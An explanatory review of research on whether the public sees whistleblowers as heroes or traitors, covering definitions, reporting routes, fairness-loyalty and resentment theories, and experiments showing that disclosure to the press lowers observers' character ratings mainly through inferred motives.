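# Public Perceptions of Whistleblowers as Heroes or Traitors

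## What whistleblowing is and how judgments of it are measured

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organization who discloses its wrongdoing, or a danger it creates, to someone who may be able to act. An accountant who tells the tax authority about her firm's false invoices is one example. As early as 1778, the Continental Congress, the governing body of the new United States, required everyone in its service to report misconduct and fraud to "Congress or any proper authority", according to Bunk's *Whistleblowing*.

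People disagree sharply about whistleblowers. Boot (2022) observes in the encyclopedia article *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that a person who goes to the media often ends up "either reviled as a traitor or extolled as a hero". Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked thousands of classified documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, is the familiar example. Researchers have looked for explanations in group loyalty, the motives people attribute to whistleblowers, the choice of whom to tell, party politics and question wording.

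The same disagreement matters for AI lab insiders, the current and former employees of companies that build the most capable AI models. When an insider raises a safety concern, what leads the public to side with the insider or with the company? Most research on whistleblowing concerns other industries and governments, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to AI labs.

### Where definitions disagree

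There is no generally agreed definition of whistleblowing. Hersh, in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, lists the main disputes: whether the whistleblower must belong to the organization, whether motive matters, and whether the disclosure must go outside the organization without its permission. Suppose, for illustration, that Marta tests safety valves for a company that makes gas heaters. She finds that her department has changed failed test results to passes, and the heaters are already on sale.

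In the most influential definition, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organization disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act. Marta qualifies because she works for the company and lacks the authority to stop the practice herself. She would still qualify if she resigned first, if she stayed anonymous, or if her job required her to report false results. Practices are "illegitimate" when they fall outside the authority that members and society accept an organization as having. If Marta simply disliked the design of the heaters and proposed a better one, that would be a suggestion, or perhaps some other form of dissent, rather than whistleblowing.

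Near and Miceli also count a report to the company's own compliance office as whistleblowing. Some earlier writers counted only disclosures to outsiders, while others also accepted internal complaints if they reached someone besides the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli pointed out that a report to anyone may be threatening, because it reveals that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and intends to stop it. They thought research should determine whether internal and outside reports differ, and that it would have to include both to do so.

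Jubb, in *Whistleblowing* (1999), argued for a much narrower definition with six elements (the act, the person, the subject, the target, the recipient and the outcome). The recipient must be external, and the person must choose freely to disclose. Jubb describes whistleblowing as a public accusation that "necessitates being disloyal" to the organization. On this view, Marta's visit to the compliance office is not whistleblowing.

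The wider definition works better for studying public opinion. Observers (the people who judge a whistleblower, whether colleagues or strangers) disagree about whether whistleblowers are disloyal, but Jubb's narrower definition assumes that every whistleblower is. It also excludes people who report internally, who are the majority in studies cited in the preamble to the European Union's whistleblower protection law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019).

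Anvari (2018), in *An Integrated and Empirically Tested Social Psychological Model of Whistleblowing*, takes a position between the two. The recipient must be outside the group that did wrong, but that group may be smaller than the organization. If only Marta's department falsified results, the compliance office is outside it. If she comes to believe that the whole company is complicit, she has to report to someone outside it. Anvari also explains that membership matters because an employee who complains about a business has a conflict of loyalties, unlike a customer.

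Near and Miceli's definition and Jubb's do not require a good motive, but some others do. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* reproduces one that requires the person to release the information "as a moral protest", and Boot's includes the aim of ending a harmful policy. *Emerging criminal and human rights issues related to whistleblowing* asks whether someone who reports for money deserves the same name as someone who reports from conscience.

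Legislators have mostly decided that motive should not matter. The European Union directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, and its preamble states that their motives are irrelevant. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblowers with axes to grind are protected* quotes a similar rule for US federal employees. The reasoning is clear, since a faulty valve is just as dangerous when an employee reports it out of anger over a missed promotion. But people who hear whistleblowers' accounts apply their own standards. *Those who listen* draws on three accounts from former employees or clients of financial firms who had witnessed fraud. All three fitted common definitions of a whistleblower, yet the researcher accepted two as legitimate and dismissed the third.

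Definitions also differ over harm that has not happened yet. If Marta's test records are honest but she calculates that the valve will crack in the first hard winter, her disclosure is a prospective warning. Jubb's full definition, which Anvari quotes, covers wrongdoing "whether actual, suspected or anticipated". *What is whistleblowing?*, a guide from the British charity Protect, includes an accident "waiting to happen". US law for federal employees, as the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board (2018) summarizes it, covers a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

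The European Union directive applies to breaches that are "very likely to occur", but a breach must be unlawful or defeat the purpose of a rule in one of the areas the directive covers. The directive may therefore not apply to a danger that no such rule addresses. Marta faces a similar difficulty under Near and Miceli's definition, because she would have to argue that selling the heater is already immoral or illegitimate.

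### Three routes for a disclosure

Marta can report the altered results to three kinds of recipient. Telling the company's compliance office is an internal report. Sending the records to the government's product-safety authority is a report to a regulator. Giving them to a newspaper or posting them online is a disclosure to the press, a term that here includes any disclosure to the public.

The word "external" has more than one definition in this field. Under the directive, an external report is one made to an authority, and "public disclosure" is a separate category. Jubb's definition counts any outside body able to put the matter right as an external recipient. A finding about "external whistleblowing" may therefore concern regulators, newspapers or both.

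The law often attaches different conditions to each route. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that in Britain a worker who goes to a regulator must reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that the allegations are substantially true. A worker who goes to the media must meet those conditions too, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances and not for personal gain. Motive, which most of these rules set aside, therefore matters when a worker goes to the media. If Marta went to the media without giving her employer a chance to fix the problem, she may struggle to show that she acted reasonably. The European Union directive tells governments to encourage internal reports where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but it also lets people go straight to an authority.

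The Dodd-Frank Act, an American law on financial regulation, gives employees a reason to report outside their company. It defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Finds Dodd-Frank Does Not Protect Internal Whistleblowers* describes a unanimous 2018 ruling that the act's protection against retaliation therefore did not cover an employee who had reported only inside his company. Most people would probably still call him a whistleblower.

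One person may use all three routes in turn. Anvari describes Thomas Drake, who took his concerns first to senior managers at the National Security Agency, then to the Department of Defense and other officials, and finally to the media. Anvari also cites an analysis of 51 cases from 1980, in which whistleblowers typically began with their immediate supervisor and went to regulators or the media only after people higher up had failed to act. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* describes a case with fewer steps. Susan Ray first complained inside a Canadian hospital about a fellow nurse's treatment of psychiatric patients. When that achieved nothing, she went to the profession's regulator, which angered her colleagues.

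These histories make reporting routes harder to compare. By the time a real whistleblower in Marta's position calls a newspaper, she may have spent a year sending emails that were ignored. An observer who knows about the emails is judging a different series of events from one who knows only about the call.

### What "public approval" can mean

Researchers and pollsters measure approval of whistleblowers in at least five ways. Suppose Marta chose the newspaper, and the folder she gave it also contained customers' names and addresses. Owen, another invented character, reads about the leak and answers five questions.

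| Measure | Question | Owen's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character judgment | How honest, fair and good a person is Marta, from 1 to 6? | 5 |
| Forced-choice label | Is she a "whistle-blower" or a "traitor"? | Whistle-blower |
| Support for legal protection | Should the law stop companies from firing people who disclose safety faults? | Yes |
| Support for punishment | Should a court fine Marta for releasing customers' details? | Yes |
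| Willingness to work beside her | Would you want Marta on your team? | No |

Owen's views are consistent. He thinks Marta is honest and that heater companies should not be able to silence people like her. He also thinks the customers did nothing to deserve having their addresses passed to a newspaper. And he runs a team that handles confidential bids, where he would worry about a colleague who might call a reporter before speaking to him. A pollster would count him among Marta's supporters after asking only for a label, but among her critics after asking only about the fine.

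A moral character judgment is about the person, so an observer can rate Marta's character highly while thinking that her disclosure was illegal or did no good. A forced-choice question makes people pick one of two labels, so the results don't show who would have said "both" or "neither". Questions about legal protection usually concern whistleblowers in general, which makes protection easy to support, whereas questions about punishment tend to concern a particular person and act. Willingness to work with the whistleblower gets the least attention in public debate, but it may matter most to Marta, because colleagues and managers are the people who can retaliate.

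### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why people might admire or resent a whistleblower, but it cannot show how many do. Some of it is philosophy about what people ought to think of whistleblowing. For instance, *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) compares the view that whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of individual conscience with the view that it is an ordinary duty that helps an organization correct itself.

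Experiments can show that one feature of a situation changes people's judgments. In a vignette experiment, participants read randomly varied versions of a short story and rate someone in it. In a laboratory experiment, participants face a real, small-scale situation, such as seeing another player cheat for money. Both give researchers more control over the situation but make it less realistic.

Polls can show how many people in a population gave a certain answer to a certain question at a certain time. Workplace surveys can show what employees say they have seen, done and suffered. One of the early large ones, *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985), used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organizations. It found that people who had observed wrongdoing were more likely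 to report it if it was serious and the evidence convincing. The results of such surveys depend on who replies. Near and Miceli describe an earlier survey of 12,000 US federal employees in which about 65 percent replied, and the rest may have had different experiences. The answers also depend on what employees take "whistleblowing" to mean. *Blowing The Whistle*, a report on a survey of federal employees, suggests that a mismatch between their definition and the legal one may explain one of its results.

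Cases can show how events unfolded and what happened to the whistleblower afterwards. They are a poor guide to what is typical, because well-known cases became famous by being unusual.

Random assignment means that chance decides which version of a story each participant reads. Suppose 400 people read about Marta, half in a version where she goes to the regulator and half in one where she goes to the press. With groups of that size, chance spreads age, politics and temperament roughly evenly between the two. If the press group rates her clearly lower, the route in the story is the likely cause. Without random assignment, the difference might come from who happened to hear about each route.

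The margin of error describes how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because the pollsters asked a sample instead of everyone. For a random sample of 1,000 people and a result near 50 percent, it is about 3 percentage points, so about 95 of every 100 such polls would land within 3 points of the true figure. If a poll finds 52 percent saying "whistle-blower" and 48 percent saying "traitor", the public could therefore be evenly split. For a subgroup of 250 people, such as the supporters of one party, the margin grows to about 6 points. The margin of error does not cover errors from loaded wording or from people who refuse to answer.

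Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. Suppose that readers rate Marta's character 1.0 point lower when she goes to the press, and researchers suspect that this is because readers infer a bad motive. They measure how strongly each reader believes that she wanted to hurt the company. Say that the press version raises this belief by 1.5 points and that, among readers of the same version, each extra point of belief goes with a character rating 0.4 points lower. Inferred motive then accounts for 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 points of the drop, and the remaining 0.4 points come from the choice to go to the press itself or from something that nobody measured.

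The evidence is weakest on whether readers' beliefs about Marta's motives affected their ratings. Only the version each reader saw was randomized, so some readers may have disliked her first and then assumed she had a bad motive. The calculation would give the same result either way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the motive as well, for example by telling a random half of the readers that Marta had just lost a promotion.

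## Theories of why whistleblowers divide opinion: fairness, loyalty and resentment of dissenters

Psychologists usually explain the divided reaction to whistleblowers as a conflict between fairness, which means holding everyone to the same rules, and loyalty, which means standing by one's own group. An employee who learns that her department has falsified its test results can be fair by reporting her colleagues or loyal by protecting them, but it is hard to be both. Other theories start from loyalty to a larger group, the guilt of people who kept quiet, or the way groups treat members who break their norms.

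### The fairness-loyalty trade-off

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) proposed that people decide whether to report wrongdoing by weighing fairness against loyalty. Its five studies used paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured or varied | Result |
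|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | Preference for fairness over loyalty, and willingness to report seven offenses | Correlation of 0.28 |
| 2a | 142 | Short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse | Willingness to report of 4.98 after fairness essays and 4.47 after loyalty essays, on a 7-point scale (d = 0.47) |
| 2b | 151 | The same essays, presented as a separate study | 4.67 against 4.30 (d = 0.36) |
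| 3 | 135 | Memories of a real occasion when the person reported someone, or chose not to | People who reported rated fairness 7.98 and loyalty 4.72 out of 10 as reasons; people who did not rated them 4.51 and 7.55 |
| 4 | 157 | Essays on fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then a chance to report one for poor work | 4.36 against 3.72 on a 7-point scale (d = 0.37) |

A correlation of 0.28 is modest, with differences in values accounting for about 8 percent of the differences in willingness to report. A d of 0.47 means that the average answers after the fairness essays and the loyalty essays were a little under half a standard deviation apart. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary.

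In the first study, the offenses ranged from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, and the offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. Willingness to report fell steadily with closeness, from 5.32 for strangers to 4.27 for relatives. The essays in study 2a had the most effect when the offender was close to the participant. Willingness to report a relative was 4.44 after the fairness essays and 3.56 after the loyalty essays, but the two groups hardly differed for strangers. This makes sense if fairness and loyalty conflict only when a person has some loyalty to the offender.

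Study 4 came closest to real reporting. Participants wrote out the numbers from 1 to 30 in words, then saw careless work supposedly done by an earlier participant, whom the researchers had invented, and said whether that person should be blocked from future studies. They believed the decision was real, but they risked nothing by reporting the person and had never met them.

None of the essay experiments included a group that wrote about neither value, so they could not show whether thinking about fairness made people more willing to report, thinking about loyalty made them less willing, or both. *Whistleblowing in Political Parties* (Dawson, 2025) added a control group in a preregistered experiment (one whose hypotheses are publicly recorded in advance) with 1,053 Swedish politicians. One group read about how much voters value loyalty in politicians and picked the best reason for being loyal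 to one's party. Another group did the same for fairness, and the control group read nothing. All three groups then rated how likely they would be to report four cases of misconduct in their own party.

The politicians who had read about fairness scored 0.21 points higher than the control group on a 7-point scale, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading about loyalty had no detectable effect. Dawson attributes this to politicians being loyal to their party by default, so that a reminder adds nothing. That is plausible, but the reminder barely changed how important the politicians rated loyalty, so the experiment cannot show what would happen in a party where loyalty did increase.

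Dawson also asked politicians to imagine that they had reported a case inside the party and that several weeks had passed without action. They became considerably more willing to go to an outside authority or a journalist, and the change was almost identical in all three groups. The value they had just read about no longer made a difference once the party had ignored a report.

Apart from the memories in study 3, these results all concern stated intentions or decisions with nothing at stake. Dungan, Young and Waytz studied actual decisions at work in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, using a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. About 3,800 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. The researchers compared 1,764 who had reported it with 1,312 who had told nobody, and tested 14 possible predictors, including job satisfaction,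 fear of reprisal and trust in the organization.

Concern for people outside the organization was the strongest predictor of reporting. Each extra point on a 5-point scale raised the odds of reporting by 32 percent, which would increase a 50 percent chance to about 57 percent. Each extra point of concern about loyalty cut the odds by about 12 percent, which would reduce a 50 percent chance to about 47 percent. Fear of reprisal predicted what employees said they would do in a hypothetical case, but not what they had done.

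The loyalty result is the weaker of the two. It became only borderline significant when Dungan and colleagues took account of how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. Their loyalty scale also included worries about being seen as disloyal and damaging relationships with coworkers, which are partly worries about oneself. Employees answered after the event, so some may have described their values in a way that justified what they had done.

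A second study by the same team reduced that last problem by asking 150 American workers about their values and workplaces before mentioning whistleblowing. Only concern for others and loyalty predicted whether they said they would report wrongdoing. The workers then rated how important each of the 14 factors was for predicting whether someone at their own organization would report. Concern for others ranked ninth and loyalty eleventh, well below fear of reprisal. If people generally underrate moral reasons, they may be slow to credit Marta with any, although the workers were not judging a particular whistleblower.

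### From predicting whistleblowers to judging them

Nearly all of this research explains who would blow the whistle. Observers may also judge whistleblowers by weighing fairness against loyalty, but that is an inference from the research and could be wrong. For example, someone might be too loyal to report a friend but still admire a person who did.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Whistleblowers Seen as Heroes or Snitches?* (2024) describes six studies in which Zachariah Berry, Ike Silver and Alex Shaw tested how observers judge whistleblowers. In one, 200 people read about a technology worker who learns that a coworker has been stealing computer code. The researchers randomly varied whether the two were close friends or acquaintances, and whether the worker reported the theft to anyone in charge. Participants rated a worker who reported it as much more moral and a better leader than one who stayed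 silent. Reporting a friend seemed far more disloyal than reporting an acquaintance, but no less moral.

So observers noticed the witness's disloyalty but did not think the witness less moral for it. This counts against the simplest extension of the trade-off, in which every gain in fairness comes with a moral penalty for disloyalty. Loyalty may instead affect a separate judgment about whether someone would make a good friend. Owen made both judgments when he thought Marta honest but did not want her on his team.

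Witnesses did not always get moral credit for reporting a coworker. When they reported bad programming rather than theft, observers saw them as no more moral than witnesses who kept quiet. Observers also gave no moral credit for reporting a disliked coworker, because they suspected a grudge.

The people in these studies had no connection to the company in the story. Pacilli, Giovannelli and colleagues (2023), in *Heroes or traitors?*, found that such a connection can turn approval of a whistleblower into disapproval. Participants reacted negatively to whistleblowers in the first study and positively in the second. The third study varied how much the accused group mattered to participants, who looked down on the whistleblower when the group was highly relevant to them and approved when it was not. How much people valued loyalty and fairness also influenced their evaluations. These findings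 are some of the best support for extending the trade-off to observers, and they suggest that loyalty counts against whistleblowers mainly among people with a stake in the accused group.

### Loyalty to a larger group

A whistleblower may not see reporting as disloyal. Waytz and colleagues acknowledged this, using the philosopher Richard Rorty's phrase "larger loyalty" to mean allegiance to society as a whole. In *Conflicting Loyalties*, van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) developed the idea into a rival account, in which whistleblowers are torn between two loyalties rather than between loyalty and fairness. Their example is Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook employee who disclosed that politicians were misusing the platform. She described herself as "caught between my loyalties to the company and my loyalties to the world".

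Their account relies on construal level theory, which holds that concrete thinking draws attention to what is close, while abstract thinking gives more weight to what is distant and general. Marta sees her coworkers every day, but the people who buy heaters are a category to her. The account therefore predicts that loyal people will protect the department when they think concretely and the public when they think abstractly. How abstractly people think should make less difference if they are concerned with fairness, because the same rules apply to both groups.

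In the first test, 393 online workers completed a questionnaire on how abstractly they think. One item asked whether analyzing a dataset is better described as "identifying trends" or "comparing numbers". The workers then wrote essays on loyalty or fairness, and judged answers from an invented fellow worker who had obviously lied. Among those who had written about loyalty, abstract thinkers were more likely to call the answers untrustworthy, but abstract thinking made no reliable difference among those who had written about fairness.

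The second test, with 192 people, varied how long ago the fellow worker had broken the rules, on the theory that people think more abstractly about distant events. Among people who had written about loyalty, the average score for reporting the violation rose from 4.44 when it had happened 24 hours earlier to 5.09 when it had happened 12 months earlier. Among those who had written about fairness, the score fell from 5.41 to 4.76, which the researchers had not predicted.

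This evidence is suggestive at best. The rise in the loyalty group was statistically significant at the usual threshold only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A year's distance may also have reduced people's anger at the offense. But the two experiments raise doubt about the original trade-off. Averaged over everyone, the choice of essay made no significant difference in either experiment, even though the first had more than twice as many participants as any study by Waytz and colleagues. Fairness essays led to more reporting only among people who thought concretely or were judging a recent offense.

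The third study is more relevant to public opinion because its 355 participants rated how acceptable it would be for other people to blow the whistle. In one story, a political aide could expose a politician, and in the other, a researcher could expose questionable practices in a laboratory. People who thought abstractly identified slightly more with all humanity. Among participants who valued loyalty highly, those who identified more with all humanity approved more of whistleblowing. The effect was tiny, and the full model explained only about 2 percent of the differences in approval. People who valued loyalty did not disapprove of whistleblowing more than others did, contrary to what one would expect if loyalty simply worked against whistleblowers.

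Dawson's findings on politicians also hint that loyalty can favor disclosure. The politicians were much more willing to report serious misconduct than minor misconduct when one person was responsible, but severity made little difference when the whole party was at fault. Dawson suggests that exposing one bad member can protect the party from a larger scandal, so reporting may be both fair and loyal.

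### Why moral acts can cause resentment

None of this explains why people would resent a whistleblower who hasn't accused their friends or harmed a group they care about. One possible explanation is do-gooder derogation, the tendency to disparage people because they behaved morally. Suppose everyone in Marta's department knew about the altered results and told themselves that nothing could be done. When Marta reports the results, she shows that they could have acted. Her colleagues can either admit that they should have done so or protect their opinion of themselves by deciding that she is self-righteous.

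In a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, participants who had agreed to make a speech against their own beliefs disliked a person who refused on principle. People who had only watched preferred the refuser to someone who complied. The same split appeared with a task that participants could recognize as racist. The dislike depended on participants expecting the refuser to look down on them, and it disappeared when they had first described a trait or value important to them. This last result supports the idea that people find fault with a refuser to protect their self-image, because those who feel secure about themselves have less need to do so.

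Minson and Monin followed this up in 2012 by studying meat eaters' opinions of vegetarians. Nearly half of the participants came up with negative words for vegetarians, and the words were more negative the more participants expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians less favorably after being asked to imagine what vegetarians thought of meat eaters' morals. No vegetarian had criticized them, so expecting criticism was enough to lower their ratings.

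The people in these experiments refused to take part in something, but they did not report anybody. Marta's report makes her colleagues uncomfortable, but some of them may also lose their jobs, and they could resent her for that alone. Still, several researchers have applied the idea to whistleblowing. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note that people who took part in wrongdoing often denigrate dissenters. *Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers' Moral Characters* (Brotzeller, van Houwelingen and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines the motives that observers infer, but it also suggests that colleagues may devalue a whistleblower who threatens their sense of being moral people.

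### When a group turns on its own member

People generally favor members of their own group, but they sometimes judge a bad member more harshly than an equally bad outsider. Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens named this the black sheep effect in 1988. They asked Belgian students to rate likeable and unlikeable students who were either Belgian or North African. The Belgians rated likeable Belgians more favorably than likeable North Africans, but unlikeable Belgians less favorably than unlikeable North Africans. The usual explanation is that an objectionable member threatens the group's image, so other members distance themselves from that person.

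This theory is hard to apply to whistleblowing because either the wrongdoer or the whistleblower could be the black sheep. If Marta's coworkers take pride in making safe heaters, the people who falsified the results have disgraced the department. If the coworkers believe that problems should stay inside the department, Marta has disgraced it. The theory predicts that a group will harshly judge whoever broke its norm, so we need to know which norm the coworkers hold before we can predict how they will treat Marta.

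Rullo, Presaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Omertà in intragroup cheating*, studied whether people protect cheats from their own group. In their first experiment, 103 British participants played an investment game with two partners, who were supposedly either British or from another country. A fake technical error then appeared to erase the record of winnings, so participants had to report their own and could exaggerate. One partner then boasted in a chat message of having exaggerated. Participants with British partners cheated more and reported the boastful partner less often.

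In a second experiment, participants who had no opportunity to cheat reported cheats from their own country and from abroad equally often. Shared nationality protected cheats only when the witness had also been able to cheat. It did not lead to the harsher treatment that the black sheep effect might suggest. The experiments measured reporting rather than opinions of whistleblowers, but the results are consistent with do-gooder derogation in that people who share in the wrongdoing behave differently from people who do not.

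### What each theory predicts about three observers

Suppose Marta's disclosure embarrasses a government minister who approved the heaters, and Marta is known to support the rival party. A colleague from her department, a stranger in another city and a supporter of the minister's party all hear about it. The predictions below come from the theories, and nobody has tested all of them together.

| Theory | Colleague | Stranger | Political opponent |
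|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-loyalty trade-off | Disapproves if loyalty to the department outweighs fairness to customers | Approves, having no loyalty to the department | Disapproves if loyalty to the party outweighs fairness |
| Conflicting loyalties | Disapproves when thinking of coworkers, approves when thinking of the public | Approves, as a member of the public that she protects | Disapproves when thinking of the party, approves when thinking of the country |
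| Do-gooder derogation | Resents her if he knew and kept quiet | Admires her, having nothing to feel guilty about | Resents her only if he had excused the fault himself |
| Black sheep effect | Judges her harshly if the department expects silence, and the falsifiers harshly if it values honesty | Judges both less severely than an insider would | Judges her less severely than a fellow party supporter who made the same accusation |

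The theories make the same prediction about the stranger, and the studies by Berry, Silver and Shaw support it. They differ most over a colleague who did not know that the results were false. According to do-gooder derogation, he has no reason to resent Marta because he never had to choose between speaking and keeping quiet, whereas the trade-off between fairness and loyalty gives him almost as much reason as anyone else in the department. A study comparing colleagues who knew about wrongdoing with colleagues who did not could help to separate the effects of guilt from those of loyalty.

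A political opponent's judgment depends mostly on which party the disclosure damages. If Marta had worked for her own party and exposed its misconduct, supporters of the rival party would still be her opponents, but they would have no reason to condemn her out of loyalty. Her fellow party members would, and because of the black sheep effect they might judge her more harshly than they would judge a rival who made the same accusation.

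Atkinson, Wesselmann and Lannin (2022) approach such cases through people's values and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Their example is Alexander Vindman, the US Army officer who testified to Congress in 2019 about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. Someone who admired both Trump and military officers would have found the testimony uncomfortable, and could have relieved the discomfort by doubting Vindman's honesty or by thinking less of Trump.

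## Experiments on the route of disclosure and the motives observers infer

Experiments on the route of disclosure give different groups the same story about wrongdoing and change only whom the whistleblower tells. Brotzeller and colleagues (2025) ran a set of these experiments in Germany. They argue that observers cannot see a whistleblower's motive, so they have to infer it from what the person did, and the choice of recipient is one of the few clues they have. If going to a newspaper looks like an attempt to humiliate someone, observers may think less of the whistleblower's character even when the accusation is true.

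### The motives people name

Brotzeller and colleagues first asked which motives come to mind when people explain an employee's response to wrongdoing. In Study 1, 201 people from university mailing lists read that several employees of an insurance company had given customers misleading advice about its products, and that another employee, Stephan, had found out. Participants were randomly assigned to read that he kept quiet, told the company's compliance department, told the German financial regulator or told a national newspaper. They then explained in their own words why he had acted that way. Two coders who did not know the study's purpose sorted the answers into categories, and could put one answer into several.

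| Motive | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Wanting to help other people | 52% |
| Individualistic | Wanting something for oneself | 36% |
| Deontic | Wanting to do the right thing because it is right | 31% |
| Competitive | Wanting to harm someone | 12% |

The researchers took three of these categories from earlier work on forgiveness and revenge. They added the deontic motive, a sense of duty, after finding answers that fitted none of the three. When Stephan kept quiet, nobody attributed this motive to him, and people mostly explained his silence by self-interest. When he disclosed the wrongdoing, by any route, they most often thought he wanted to help others, and next most often that he felt a duty. Some people named several motives, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent, and one observer can think a whistleblower both principled and vindictive.

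The percentage for duty depends heavily on who codes the answers. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had a language model recode the same answers, and it found duty in 72 to 74 percent of those about a report to the compliance department or the regulator. The human coders found it in 31 percent. That figure includes people who read about silence, but excluding them would raise it only to about 41 percent. The model and the human coders agreed much more closely on which motives were more common in which version, and both found a wish to harm in roughly one answer in eight. The list of motives is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

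### Character ratings by route

Studies 2 and 3 moved the story to a hospital. Participants imagined being physicians and learned that Dr Schmitt, a member of their team, had billed a health insurer for more services than patients had received. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, discovered this and, depending on the version, told nobody, the hospital's compliance department, "the relevant authorities" or a national newspaper. Both doctors were men in some versions and women in others. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), participants rated 12 statements about Bauer's motives, three for each motive, and 16 about Bauer's character, such as "Dr Bauer is honest".

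Study 2 had 125 participants. Study 3 repeated the experiment with 742 members of an online panel, after the researchers preregistered their hypotheses. The table gives Study 3's average ratings. The motive ratings come from Wu and Dreher's (2026) reanalysis of the public data, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*.

| Rating of Bauer (1 to 6) | Silence | Internal report | Report to regulator | Disclosure to press |
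|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | 2.64 | 4.07 | 3.87 | 2.83 |
| Sense of duty | 2.33 | 5.09 | 4.86 | 3.49 |
| Wish to help others | 3.16 | 3.42 | 3.16 | 2.66 |
| Self-interest | 3.28 | 2.56 | 2.67 | 3.68 |
| Wish to harm | 1.88 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 3.74 |
| Number of participants | 179 | 189 | 190 | 184 |

Participants rated Bauer's moral character only 0.20 points lower when Bauer went to the regulator instead of the compliance department. Going to the newspaper instead of the regulator lowered the rating by another 1.04 points, more than a full standard deviation. Brotzeller and colleagues also reported that people judge internal whistleblowers more favorably than those who go outside, but that comparison combined the regulator and the press into one group. The combined gap was 0.72 points, and most of it came from the press, so someone who read only that result could easily overestimate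 how much going to a regulator lowers the rating.

Bauer also scored about the same after exposing the fraud in a newspaper (2.83) as after telling nobody (2.64), a difference of 0.19 points. The researchers did not test this pair separately, but a rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations puts the true difference between zero and 0.4 points.

The routes ranked in the same order in Study 2, with 4.34 for the internal report, 4.05 for the regulator, 3.38 for the press and 2.70 for silence, but this time the press whistleblower scored clearly higher than the silent witness, by 0.68 points. Only about 30 people read each version, so the gap might have been a good deal smaller or larger with other participants, and chance could explain why the two studies differ. In both studies, a whistleblower who went to the press got much less credit than one who went to a regulator. It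 is less certain that going to the press earns almost no credit.

Participants rated Bauer's character similarly whether Bauer stayed silent or went to the press, but for different reasons. They thought the silent Bauer had little sense of duty but did not want to hurt anyone. They thought the Bauer who went to the press had a stronger sense of duty, but also suspected much more malice and somewhat more self-interest.

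Oddly, participants rated the silent Bauer exactly as high on wanting to help others as the Bauer who told the regulator. One explanation is that the statements did not specify whom Bauer wanted to help. Saying nothing helps Dr Schmitt, and some participants may have had that in mind when they agreed that Bauer "wanted to support others". Similarly, a wish to help was the second most common explanation for Stephan's silence in Study 1. The type of wrongdoing may also matter, because misled customers are easier to picture as people in need of help than a health insurer is.

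### How much of the press penalty runs through inferred motives

In Study 3, Brotzeller and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in character ratings between the regulator and press versions was explained by the motives participants inferred. They reported a total effect of -0.52, which is half the raw gap of 1.04 points because they coded the regulator version as -1 and the press version as +1. The effect is the change in rating per unit, and the two versions are two units apart.

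The four motives accounted for -0.39 of the total effect of -0.52: the sense of duty for -0.22, the wish to harm for -0.11, the wish to help for -0.05 and self-interest for a negligible -0.01. The remaining -0.13 was a direct effect, which did not run through any of these motives. Doubling these figures converts them to points on the rating scale.

Participants rated Bauer's sense of duty at 4.86 in the regulator version and 3.49 in the press version, a drop of 1.37 points. With the version and the other motives held constant, each extra point of duty was associated with a character rating 0.32 points higher. Duty therefore accounts for 1.37 × 0.32 = 0.44 points of the gap in character ratings. The same calculation gives these results for the other motives.

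| Motive | Change from regulator to press | Change in character per extra point of the motive | Effect on character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of duty | -1.37 | +0.32 | -0.44 |
| Wish to harm | +1.45 | -0.15 | -0.22 |
| Wish to help others | -0.50 | +0.22 | -0.11 |
| Self-interest | +1.01 | -0.01 | -0.01 |
| All four motives | | | -0.78 |
| Direct effect | | | -0.26 |
| Total | | | -1.04 |

Inferred motives thus account for about three quarters of the press penalty. Going to the newspaper raised suspicion of malice slightly more than it lowered belief in Bauer's sense of duty, but the weaker belief in duty contributed twice as much to the penalty. If these links are causal, whistleblowers who have gone to the press would gain more by persuading people that they acted out of duty than by denying that they wanted revenge.

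Participants who thought Bauer selfish gave lower character ratings, with a correlation of -0.51. The figure for self-interest is tiny because these participants also tended to see more malice and less duty, and self-interest adds almost nothing once the analysis accounts for those two motives. Self-interest is hard to isolate here because nobody in the story stood to gain anything obvious, unlike in experiments that offer the whistleblower a reward.

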